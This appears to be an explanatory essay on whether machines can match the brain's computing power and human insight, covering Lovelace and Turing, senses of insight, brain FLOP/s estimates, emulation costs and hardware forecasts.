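# Can AI match human computing power and human insight?

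## The two claims and what "insight" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that require intelligence when people do them. Comparisons between such machines and the human brain often combine two claims. The first is that machines will match or exceed the brain's computing power, the amount of calculation it does each second. The second is that machines will never match human insight, however fast they become, because abstract reasoning needs something they lack. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other.

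A chessboard puzzle shows why. If you cut off two diagonally opposite corners of the board, 62 squares remain. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover them exactly? A machine could try arrangement after arrangement at enormous speed, but a person who notices the colours doesn't need to. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, and no arrangement works. On a board this small, a fast machine would also reach the answer by running out of arrangements, but extra speed does not by itself supply the idea of counting colours.

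Insight might also need less computing power than a brain has. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) reported estimates of the brain's storage from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and guessed that 10^9 would be enough for a machine to pass as human in a typed conversation. Parts of the machines of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He thought the remaining problem was "mainly one of programming".

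The two claims do have one connection. A computer that imitated the brain's workings closely enough would presumably share whatever insight those workings produce, and such a close imitation might take a great deal of computing power. But it would also require a description of what to imitate, which speed does not provide.

### The machines and how to measure them

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is how many a machine performs each second. The unit fits machines better than brains. In a sample dialogue that Turing wrote, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong. Pocket calculators overtook people at this kind of arithmetic long ago. The quantitative claim is about the work of nerve cells, which researchers have to estimate because nobody can measure it directly in FLOP/s.

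A symbolic system is a program that applies explicit rules to explicit symbols. Tax software with a written rule for every bracket is an example. A learned system is a neural network, a web of simple units with numerical weights on the connections. Its behaviour comes from adjusting those weights using examples or rewards, rather than from rules written by people. A hybrid system, also called neurosymbolic, combines a learned network with symbolic parts such as code, search or a proof checker.

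Training adjusts a network's weights. Running the trained network takes new computation for every question. Training compute is the total number of operations developers use to produce a model, excluding those used to run it. Because it is a total, measured in FLOP, it can't be compared directly with a brain's rate, which is measured in FLOP/s.

A language model is a system that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its working at length before it answers. This lets it use more computation on harder questions, and it gives researchers a written record in which to look for changes of approach.

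An agent is a model that takes actions, uses tools and reacts to the results over many steps. For example, it might run some code, read the error message and try again. In a test, the software around the model, called the harness, controls what information the model receives, what it can store and which tools it can use. The same model can score differently with different harnesses.

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which a machine can derive theorems. A proof checker is a program, such as Lean, that verifies every logical step of a proof written in its language. John McCarthy (1964), a founder of AI research, conjectured that the domino puzzle would be very difficult for programs that search for proofs, because the colour-counting argument does not translate readily into the logic they used. Paulson (1996) later concisely verified the impossibility with the proof checker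 Isabelle and called the exercise an object lesson in choosing a good formalization. Paulson chose the formalization, and Isabelle checked the steps. A checked proof is excellent evidence that a result is right, but it does not show who or what had the idea.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The dispute over quality is older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s Charles Babbage planned the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine of wheels and punched cards, which he never completed. In 1843 Ada Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator*, warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her view, it could follow an analysis and do whatever people knew how to order it to do, but it could not anticipate a new truth.

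Lovelace still thought the engine could do more than arithmetic. If someone could express the relations between musical tones in a suitable form, the engine might compose elaborate pieces of any length. Her objection therefore leaves room for output that nobody has seen before, but she denied that the machine would originate it.

Turing's best-known answer is to the version of the objection that says a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He argued that people who find this impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once, which nobody does. That is true, but it proves little about machines, since dice surprise people too. Turing expected critics to attribute the surprise to a creative act by the observer, and he answered that being surprised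 by a person or a book requires the same act. This answer applies equally to machines and people, but it doesn't show that either originates anything.

His deeper answer concerns learning. Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by reward and punishment and partly by instructions in some language, instead of programming an adult mind. Its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it. Such a machine could come to do things that nobody knew how to order it to do, so Lovelace's description would no longer fit it. This was almost pure speculation in 1950. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. Today's learned systems are child machines in this sense, because developers set up the training but do not write the resulting rules.

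A defender of Lovelace can still say that whatever a trained machine produces grew out of its training. Turing asked who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. If the defender's point is sound, it applies to people too, so it doesn't distinguish them from machines.

### Three strengths of "never"

Turing also noticed that Lovelace was describing one machine, on the evidence she had, and did not claim that no machine could ever originate anything. People who say that machines will "never" have insight may mean any of three things, and each would take different evidence to refute.

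The strongest claim is that no machine of any design could have insight. One machine with insight would refute it, and so would a sound argument that such a machine is possible, even if nobody ever built it. The claim needs a proof, because no number of past failures can establish it. Turing suspected that people who say "you will never make a machine do X" are mostly generalising from the machines they have met, which are a poor sample of possible machines.

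A narrower claim is that no machine of a given design could match human insight. Examples include the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's case against symbolic systems and the view that a network trained only on text cannot match it. Refuting such a claim requires a machine of that design to succeed, so a hybrid system's success would not refute a claim about pure language models. "Design" has to mean the program and its training rather than the circuitry because, as Turing explained, any digital computer, even Babbage's mechanical Analytical Engine, can mimic any other if it has enough storage and time.

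One can also predict that no machine will match human insight in practice, because the money, the data or the will to build one will run out first. Showing that machine insight is possible doesn't refute this prediction. Only a machine that has such insight would, and unless the forecaster names a date, waiting can't prove the forecast wrong.

Published sceptics often claim less than any of these. Roitblat, in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, argues that computers will lag behind people "for some time" on problems that need creativity or common sense. Saghafian, in *What AI is Lacking*, says that current systems lack insight and that their future is hard to predict. Both claims are limited in time, so later systems could make them outdated without settling what machines could never do.

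No evidence can count against any of the three versions of "never" if critics decide after each success that it was not insight. Turing had met critics who, once they were told how a machine did something, found the method too base to count. The only way to prevent this is to say beforehand what would count as insight, and that depends on which sense of the word is meant.

### Six senses of insight

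At least six abilities go by the name, and a machine could have some of them without the others.

Psychologists usually use "insight" to mean restructuring a problem. For example, a driver whose van is a centimetre too tall to pass under a bridge stops thinking about the bridge and lets some air out of the tyres. *Does Physical Interaction with Insight Problems Really Affect the Solution Rate?* (Macchi, Inglese and Caravona, 2026) describes restructuring as reorganising a problem's elements after an impasse, which changes how the solver represents the problem. In the domino puzzle, the solver has to stop placing dominoes and start counting colours. *Insight Problem Solving* (Batchelder and Alexander, 2012) lists the marks of insight problems: the likely first representation cannot lead to a solution, a better one leads to it quickly, and the solver already has all the knowledge needed.

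Batchelder and Alexander class the domino puzzle as a "move problem", one with a defined start, goal and set of moves. But the puzzle is also used as a test of insight, which makes it hard to draw a sharp line between insight and search. The psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon doubted that there was one. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* summarises their view as being that insight is "nothing special", because people search as they always do and the difficulty is that the space to search is huge or ill-defined. When Kaplan and Simon made the crucial features of the domino puzzle more noticeable, more people solved it. The rival theory treats the change of representation itself as central to insight. If Kaplan and Simon are right, there is no obvious reason why a machine that searches should be unable to restructure a problem.

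Controlled experiments provide evidence about this sense of insight, though nobody can observe it directly. *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026) points out that a person may solve an insight problem without any "aha" moment. A reasoning model may also write "aha" without changing its approach. In *AhaPro* (2026), a test built on rebus puzzles, only 21.1% of the apparent aha moments in models' English reasoning contained substantive restructuring, compared with 47.5% in Chinese. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a shift during reasoning only if it improves results on problems the model had not solved before.

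A logician's sense of "insight" is **seeing a truth that fixed rules cannot prove**. Suppose a clerk may certify only what a manual allows, and is given the sentence "Nobody can certify this sentence by the manual." If the manual's rules never allow a false sentence to be certified, the clerk cannot certify this one, and a bystander can see that it is therefore true. Turing called the argument that builds on such cases the mathematical objection. It has to be judged by logical proof, not by how many puzzles machines have solved.

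**Abstracting from few examples** means working out a general rule from a few cases, as when a guest watches two rounds of an unfamiliar card game and joins in the third. Roitblat suggests that people's quick, automatic thinking lets them learn without the huge number of examples that most machine learning requires, but also leads to hasty generalisations, such as a child's belief that every trip to the zoo includes cotton candy. The most informative tests of this ability use newly invented rules, which no solver can have seen before, and give only a few demonstrations of each.

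Lovelace's objection concerns **finding a new idea**, as when a cook who has run out of eggs tries the liquid from a tin of chickpeas. The evidence for this kind of insight is the record of discoveries, especially solutions to problems that experts had failed to solve, because there was no answer to copy. People still disagree about what counts. In a post from the days of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, the blogger at amistrongeryet argued that language models could not yet generate new insights, and then described a researcher in nuclear astrophysics who was stuck on how to solve certain equations. GPT-4 suggested representing possible methods as trees of arithmetic operations and searching among the trees. The blogger could not decide whether this was insight or just a known technique applied to a new problem.

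A pupil can divide by a fraction by turning it over and multiplying without **understanding why** this works. An oral examination is the usual way to check, and Turing imagined one for a machine that writes sonnets. The examiner asks why the poem says "a summer's day" and not a winter's day, and whether Mr Pickwick would mind being compared to Christmas, which is a winter's day. Evidence of insight in this sense comes from follow-up questions and altered cases, and a correct answer alone counts for little. The same blog offers a more demanding standard, a short explanation of a large set of facts. For example, the idea that planets circle the Sun explained their complicated paths across the night sky.

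The last kind of insight is **judging what matters**, as when a doctor hears ten symptoms and picks the one worth testing. Turing found the same ability in logic. The rules allow a very large number of sound steps at each stage of an argument, and the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. Much of what Saghafian means by insight is this kind of judgement. Saghafian and a colleague built simple mathematical models of how patients and hospitals respond when hospitals' quality records are published, to learn why publication had brought no tangible improvement in outcomes. Building a simple model depends on knowing what to leave out. In science, the ability to choose good questions, experiments and ideas before anyone knows the results is called research judgement, or research taste. A machine that can prove every theorem it is given might still be bad at choosing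 which theorems to prove. To test this ability, researchers have to record the choices of people and machines in advance and compare them with expert opinion or with what happened.

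## Estimates of the brain's computing power

Published estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a review by the research group AI Impacts. Carlsmith (2020) tried to narrow this range in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He describes the results as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

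Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, judging only by inputs and outputs. His examples include writing code for a complex software problem within an hour and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. Such tasks seem to need insight in several senses of the word. But he assumes that a powerful enough computer with the right program could do them, and he sets aside both the philosophers who deny this and the theories that the brain relies on quantum effects. Because of that assumption, his figures bear only on the quantitative claim and can't show that a machine could have insight.

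### Counting signals between neurons

A nerve cell, or neuron, sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes. They travel down a branching fibre that meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire.

In a summary of the same work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's favoured approach is the "mechanistic method", which means working out how much arithmetic would reproduce this signalling. A great deal goes on inside a neuron, but it affects what the brain can do only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can leave out or simplify most of the cell's chemistry. The count then takes two steps:

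- 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second
- 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The simplest model needs only one FLOP per spike, to add a fixed number (the strength of the synapse) to a running total in the next neuron. The figure of 100 FLOPs allows for complications.

The model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith estimates that this takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and with about 10^11 neurons the total again comes to 10^13 to 10^17. The upper figure is enough to solve equations for the electric currents through the cell's membrane, which is more detail than he expects many computational neuroscientists to think necessary. He thinks the same range plausibly covers the changes in synapse strength that come with learning, partly because many of them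 are slow, but he considers learning a significant source of uncertainty.

The result depends heavily on the firing rate. In a 1989 estimate that Carlsmith cites, Ralph Merkle assumed 10^15 synapses and ten spikes per second, which gives 10^16 operations per second. Carlsmith thinks rates like this are too high. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues), a survey of attempts to copy brains in software, reports that neurons in human recordings often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, and that some reach 10 to 20 or more during tasks. An average of 4 would raise the top of Carlsmith's range to 4×10^17, a modest change to a range that already spans four powers of ten. The recordings also cover few neurons, often in patients.

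Many other published estimates fall in or near the same range, but their agreement is weak evidence that the range is right. As Carlsmith points out, most of them multiply the number of synapses by firing rates, so if that approach is wrong, most of the estimates are wrong too.

### Scaling up from the eye

A different approach, the functional method, doesn't require a theory of which details matter. Researchers take a part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do, find how much computation the computer needs, and multiply by how many times bigger the whole brain is than that part.

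The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of neural tissue in the eye that does the first stage of seeing. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith multiplies these figures to get 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Moravec's estimate was 10^14.

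The weak point of this estimate is its assumption about what the retina does. The retina also anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells perhaps need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the same multiplication gives 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Estimates for the brain can therefore differ by eight powers of ten, depending on which of two reasonable ways of modelling the retina is used and on the choice of multiplier. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as weak evidence that his main range is too low. Nobody has shown that a program needs such a large network to do the retina's work, and the retina is more specialised and less changeable than the rest of the brain.

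Carlsmith also makes an estimate from the visual cortex, the region that processes input from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise around ten pictures per second, so the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s to match their pace. Carlsmith assumes that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex and that fully human performance would take 100 times more computation than the network uses, or 10^12 FLOP/s. The visual cortex holds perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so 10^12 FLOP/s corresponds to between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, and the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. This is well within the mechanistic range, but Carlsmith calls the 1% and the factor of 100 "very made-up".

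### The limit set by energy

Physics offers a way to estimate an upper limit on the brain's computing power. When an ordinary computer adds 2 and 3, it can keep the answer, 5, and erase the original numbers, which can't be recovered from the answer alone because 1 and 4 also add up to 5. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this minimum is about 3×10^-21 joules.

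The brain uses about 20 joules per second. Erasing one bit takes at least about 3×10^-21 joules, so the brain's energy supply could power at most about 7×10^21 bit erasures per second. If each FLOP erased only one bit, a perfect computer with that supply could perform about 7×10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gets about 10^21 if each FLOP erases eight bits, and about 10^19 if the computer multiplies numbers the way present chips do.

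Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, doesn't strictly cap the brain's computing power, because in theory a machine can carry out arbitrarily complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. If the brain worked like that, imitating it with ordinary FLOPs could take more than 10^21 per second. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the real requirement is far below that figure, mainly because biological tissue uses much more energy than the physical minimum. He cites a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that cells and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times that minimum. At those rates, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for very roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second.

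One recent estimate requires the brain to be far more efficient. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) put the brain's computing power at up to 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s, about 60 times the top of Carlsmith's main range. They simulated small balls of connected neurons, found that these settle into long repeating patterns of spikes, and proposed that the brain stores and processes information in the patterns. They then converted the activity of a whole brain built this way into an equivalent number of FLOPs. They calculate that this much computing needs at least 2.37 watts under Landauer's principle and that the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, which would make it 79% efficient.

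Ma and Guo take this as support for their figure, but any smaller figure would also fit within 3 watts. An efficiency of 79% is also hard to reconcile with Laughlin's estimate of the waste, a factor of 100,000 or more. Ma and Guo's detailed results come from simulations of very few neurons, sometimes only five, and extending them to 86 billion neurons depends on their proposed architecture. The estimate shows how much a different theory of the brain can change the number, but it gives little reason to abandon the lower range.

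### Traffic between neurons

Moving data between parts of a large computer often slows it down, so arithmetic speed can be a poor measure of its performance. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) suggested comparing brains and machines by communication instead. Supercomputer operators already run a test in which the machine builds a large network of points and lines, then searches it. The score, in traversed edges per second (TEPS), is the number of lines, or edges, the machine follows each second.

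A brain can't run the benchmark for traversed edges per second (TEPS), but it is a network, and each spike that crosses a synapse can be counted as traversing one edge. Grace multiplied 1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and got 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS. AI Impacts converted this into FLOP/s using eight supercomputers, which performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio of arithmetic to communication, it would perform about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

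This method is less independent of the mechanistic method than it seems, because both start with the same count of spikes crossing synapses. The mechanistic method multiplies that count by 1 to 100 FLOP, while this one multiplies it by about 500. The 500 is the ratio of computation to communication in supercomputers, and there is no strong reason to expect the same ratio in a brain. Carlsmith also reports a looser comparison by Paul Christiano, who judged the brain's communication to be no better than that of a single V100, a computer chip that performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. That would put the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith checked neither estimate closely and gives this method little weight.

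### "Enough" is not "equivalent"

Combining the methods, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, "which may be very hard to create". He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. Both probabilities are his own judgments, since no experiment could yet produce them. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

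An amount of computing power that is enough for a task may be more than the task needs. Carlsmith compares the question to planning a bridge. If the only bridge you know contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to build one, but a better design might need far fewer. The brain is likewise one example of a system that can do these tasks. It evolved under limits on its size, energy supply and the speed of its parts, and a machine designed from scratch might need less computation.

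The number of bricks "equivalent" to a steel bridge depends on what the comparison is for. Carlsmith finds the same problem with the brain's FLOP/s. The phrase could mean the least computation needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, by a method similar to the brain's, or with a program that engineers could realistically find. It could also mean a rating of the brain on the scale people use for computers. Taken literally, that last meaning gives absurd results. The respondent in Turing's dialogue, who takes 30 seconds to do one addition, would rate about 0.03 FLOP/s.

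Later writers have often needed a single number. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, treats 10^15 as the brain's equivalent, then multiplies it by 10 to 100 on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a unit for comparisons, without claiming that a machine of that speed would reproduce a mind. Both figures fall within 10^13 to 10^17, but they don't confirm that range because they rest on the same kind of reasoning as the earlier estimates.

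### What it would cost to copy a brain

The estimates so far are for a machine that can do the brain's tasks in its own way. Emulation is more demanding, because an emulation must produce the brain's outputs by reproducing its internal workings down to some chosen level of detail. The computing power needed varies enormously with that level. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom compared the levels in a 2008 roadmap, and AI Impacts reports their figures for the three levels that participants in their workshop found most plausible.

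| Level of emulation | What the program follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Also the voltages and currents within each neuron | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Also the amounts of various chemicals in each part of the cell | 10^25 |

The roadmap's full list extends to 10^43 FLOP/s, for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules. Even the least demanding level in the table requires more computing power than the mechanistic method estimates. The mechanistic estimate counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens once a second or less often. An emulation that advances in small time steps updates every synapse at every step, even if nothing has happened there. With 10^15 synapses, 1,000 steps per second and 10 FLOP per update, this requires 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith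 uses this calculation to question the roadmap's figure of 10^18, which seems inconsistent with how Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the other levels.

In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues re-estimated how much computing power brain emulation needs, using two kinds of model. The simpler one treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and leaks charge. The other divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own electrical behaviour, and lets synapses grow stronger or weaker for short periods. On the web page for their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they estimate that a model on the scale of the human brain would need about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). In a companion piece, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, lead researcher Schons gives a rougher estimate of 1 to 10 million operations per second for a neuron and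 its synapses. For 86 billion neurons, that is about 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, 10 to 100 times lower than the team's other estimate.

Updating synapses only when spikes arrive would cut the total by a few powers of ten, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. That would bring such an emulation close to Carlsmith's range. The saving is smaller in dense, highly active networks, and most software researchers run on modern chips isn't yet set up to update synapses this way.

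The 2025 work makes the computing requirements of emulation more concrete, but it doesn't settle how much detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" for that reason. Both of their models leave out lasting changes to synapses, so a brain emulated this way could not form new memories. An emulation that learned as people do would need more computing power.

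### Could the estimates be far too low?

Single neurons may do much more than add up their inputs. A neuron receives most of its signals on branching extensions called dendrites, which can process them before they reach the main body of the cell. Beniaguev and colleagues built a deep neural network, one with many layers of units, that imitates a cortical neuron. Carlsmith notes that using a network like theirs for every neuron could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. With 10^11 neurons, that is 10^10 FLOP/s each, or 10,000 times his highest allowance.

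However, imitating something can take much more computing than the thing itself does. Predicting the exact paths of a few molecules drifting in water would require a large computer, though the molecules compute nothing useful. A deep network can imitate a neuron with 10^10 FLOP/s, but a model that uses less computing might do as well. Zanichelli and colleagues say that in many situations two to five compartments are thought to capture the main interactions between dendrites and the cell body. That makes 10^21 FLOP/s look like an overestimate, but nobody has tested such simplified neurons in a working model of a whole human brain.

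Another objection is that neurons are only about half of the brain's cells. Most of the others are glia, which researchers long regarded as support cells but which may also help process information. Neurons also release chemicals that spread widely and alter the behaviour of whole groups of cells. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* says that including dendrites and then these slower processes raises the estimate by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith accepts that the processes may be important but doubts that modelling them takes much computation. They tend to be slower, less precise in where they act, rarer or less clearly relevant to the brain's tasks than spikes are. If a chemical drifts across a region over several seconds, a program might represent it with one number, updated occasionally, even if the chemical affects thousands of synapses.

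Experiments on worms cast some doubt on this reply. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study that stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because chemicals carried them outside the synapses. A model that left out these chemical signals would wrongly predict how the worm's neurons respond. Some of the signals act within seconds, though that is still slow compared with spikes, which last about a thousandth of a second.

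The objection about memory and bandwidth is correct. Carlsmith assumes that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough, and he says that these are often the real obstacles in practice. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strength of every synapse, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. Researchers later tested a basic human-scale model on about 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. Schons reports that the model ran 120 times slower than real time because the connections between the chips were too slow. A machine can therefore have a theoretical peak of 10^15 or even 10^19 FLOP/s and still be unable to run a brain model at the brain's speed.

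The worm *C. elegans*, about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, is the hardest case for anyone who claims to know what a brain computes. Scientists have had a map of its connections since 1986, but no simulation yet behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. One recent model, BAAIWorm, covers 136 of the neurons and reproduces a zigzag crawl. Researchers lack measurements of how most of the worm's neurons respond to their inputs, which the map doesn't provide. Zanichelli and colleagues say that ordinary consumer hardware has enough computing power to simulate a worm. The connections also vary between worms, and even those of the same age can differ in 40% to 50% of their synapses.

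So the worm weakens the case for trusting the FLOP/s figures, though it doesn't show that they are too low. The mechanistic method depends on knowing which details a model can leave out, and the best way to find out would be to build a complete working model of a simple animal and then remove details from it. The functional method is less affected because it starts from programs that already do a job. Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly, which has a much larger brain. Schons describes a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons, built from the animal's wiring diagram, that matched what biologists already knew about the circuits for feeding and grooming.

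## Machine computing power and its projections

Long before Carlsmith compared estimates of the brain's computing power, forecasters were predicting when hardware would match it. They chose an estimate for the brain, plotted the past growth of machine computing power, and extended the curve until it reached that estimate. Several of the predicted dates have now passed.

### The classic forecasts and their record

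Hans Moravec's *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998) charts how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. By his account, the amount doubled about every two years for decades after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs 10^14 calculations per second, and he concluded that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s.

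The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar curve in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) but set a higher target. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second, which gives 2×10^16. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that target around 2010 and a $1,000 computer around 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he lowered the target to 10^16 and kept roughly the same dates. He also expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

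Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation extrapolated the trend in supercomputer performance to estimate when machines could run models of the brain at three levels of detail. The earliest dates were 2019 for a spiking neural network (10^18 FLOP/s), 2033 for an electrical model (10^22 FLOP/s) and 2044 for a chemical model (10^25 FLOP/s).

| Forecast | Target, per second | Date given | What happened |
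|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, cheap machines | 10^14 | 2020s | Reached, if low-precision arithmetic counts |
| Kurzweil, supercomputers | 2×10^16 | About 2010 | Reached in 2013 |
| Kurzweil, $1,000 computer | 10^16 to 2×10^16 | About 2020 | Not reached by 2025 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, supercomputers | 10^18 | 2019 | Reached in 2022 |

The supercomputer dates were about three years too early. China's Tianhe-2 passed Kurzweil's first target in 2013, and the American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022.

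Cheap machines are harder to compare with the projections, because a chip does more operations per second when each number has fewer binary digits. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale in 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 10^14 operations per second on 32-bit numbers and up to 3.4×10^15 on 4-bit numbers. Excluding the price of the rest of the computer, each $1,000 buys about 5×10^13 operations per second at 32 bits or up to 1.7×10^15 at 4 bits. Moravec's target lies between these two figures. Kurzweil's target is higher than both, even though the card went on sale five years after his date.

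Kurzweil's projection missed because computing prices began falling more slowly. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an estimate that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, doubling about every 21 months. At that rate, computing power would grow less than 3,000-fold in twenty years, compared with a million-fold if it doubled every year.

AI nevertheless got far more computing power than falling prices alone would have provided. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that the computation used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. According to Heffernan, developers of leading models since 2018 have each year used about 1.7 times as many chips, run them about 1.5 times as long, and had chips about 1.4 times as fast. Most of the growth therefore came from using more chips and running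 them for longer, which a chart of computing power per $1,000 cannot show.

### What today's machines amount to in brains

AI chips differ too much in performance for a simple count to measure their total computing power. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI therefore converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, based on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations. An H100 can perform about 2×10^15 of these per second at its peak. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, which summarises Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents by early 2026. Multiplying the two gives a combined peak of about 3.4×10^22 operations per second.

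Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* reports that China's LineShine is the fastest supercomputer on the November 2026 TOP500 list, which ranks machines by a test in 64-bit arithmetic. LineShine must therefore be faster than El Capitan, the American machine that led the list in 2025 with 1.8×10^18 FLOP/s. The table uses El Capitan's speed as a minimum for LineShine's.

A brain-equivalent is a machine's speed divided by an estimate of the brain's. The last three columns use the bottom, the middle and the top of Carlsmith's range.

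| Hardware | Peak operations per second | Brains at 10^13 | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 chip (2022) | 2×10^15 | 200 | 2 | 0.02 |
| One Rubin chip (2026) | 5×10^16 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Fastest supercomputer, at least | 1.8×10^18 | 180,000 | 1,800 | 18 |
| One large AI data centre | 1.4×10^21 | 140 million | 1.4 million | 14,000 |
| World stock of AI chips, early 2026 | 3.4×10^22 | 3.4 billion | 34 million | 340,000 |

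The Rubin figure, from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, is for 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, so it overstates the newer chip's advantage. Amazon built the data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI rates the site's computing power as equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s.

Depending on the brain estimate, the world's AI chips match the combined computing power of the brains of a medium-sized city or of two-fifths of humanity. But machines have already matched the raw computing power of one brain, unless the brain's requirement is far above the usual estimates. The fastest supercomputer exceeds a single brain in all three columns. On paper, the New Carlisle data centre exceeds even 10^21 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thought it unlikely that performing the brain's tasks takes more than that.

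These are peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. As a rough check, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses the electricity that data centres consumed in 2024 to estimate AI computing power at 2×10^21 to 11×10^21 FLOP/s, after allowing for cooling, idle hardware and ordinary computing work. The world's stock has been growing more than threefold a year, so the two calculations are compatible.

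The supply of AI computing power is still growing quickly, but more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Counting operations leaves out memory and data movement, which a second measure includes. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* how many requests from AI agents all the chips sold so far could serve at once. In this calculation, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT, each request has 262,000 tokens (pieces of words) already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result therefore depends on the size and speed of a chip's memory and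 on its links to other chips.

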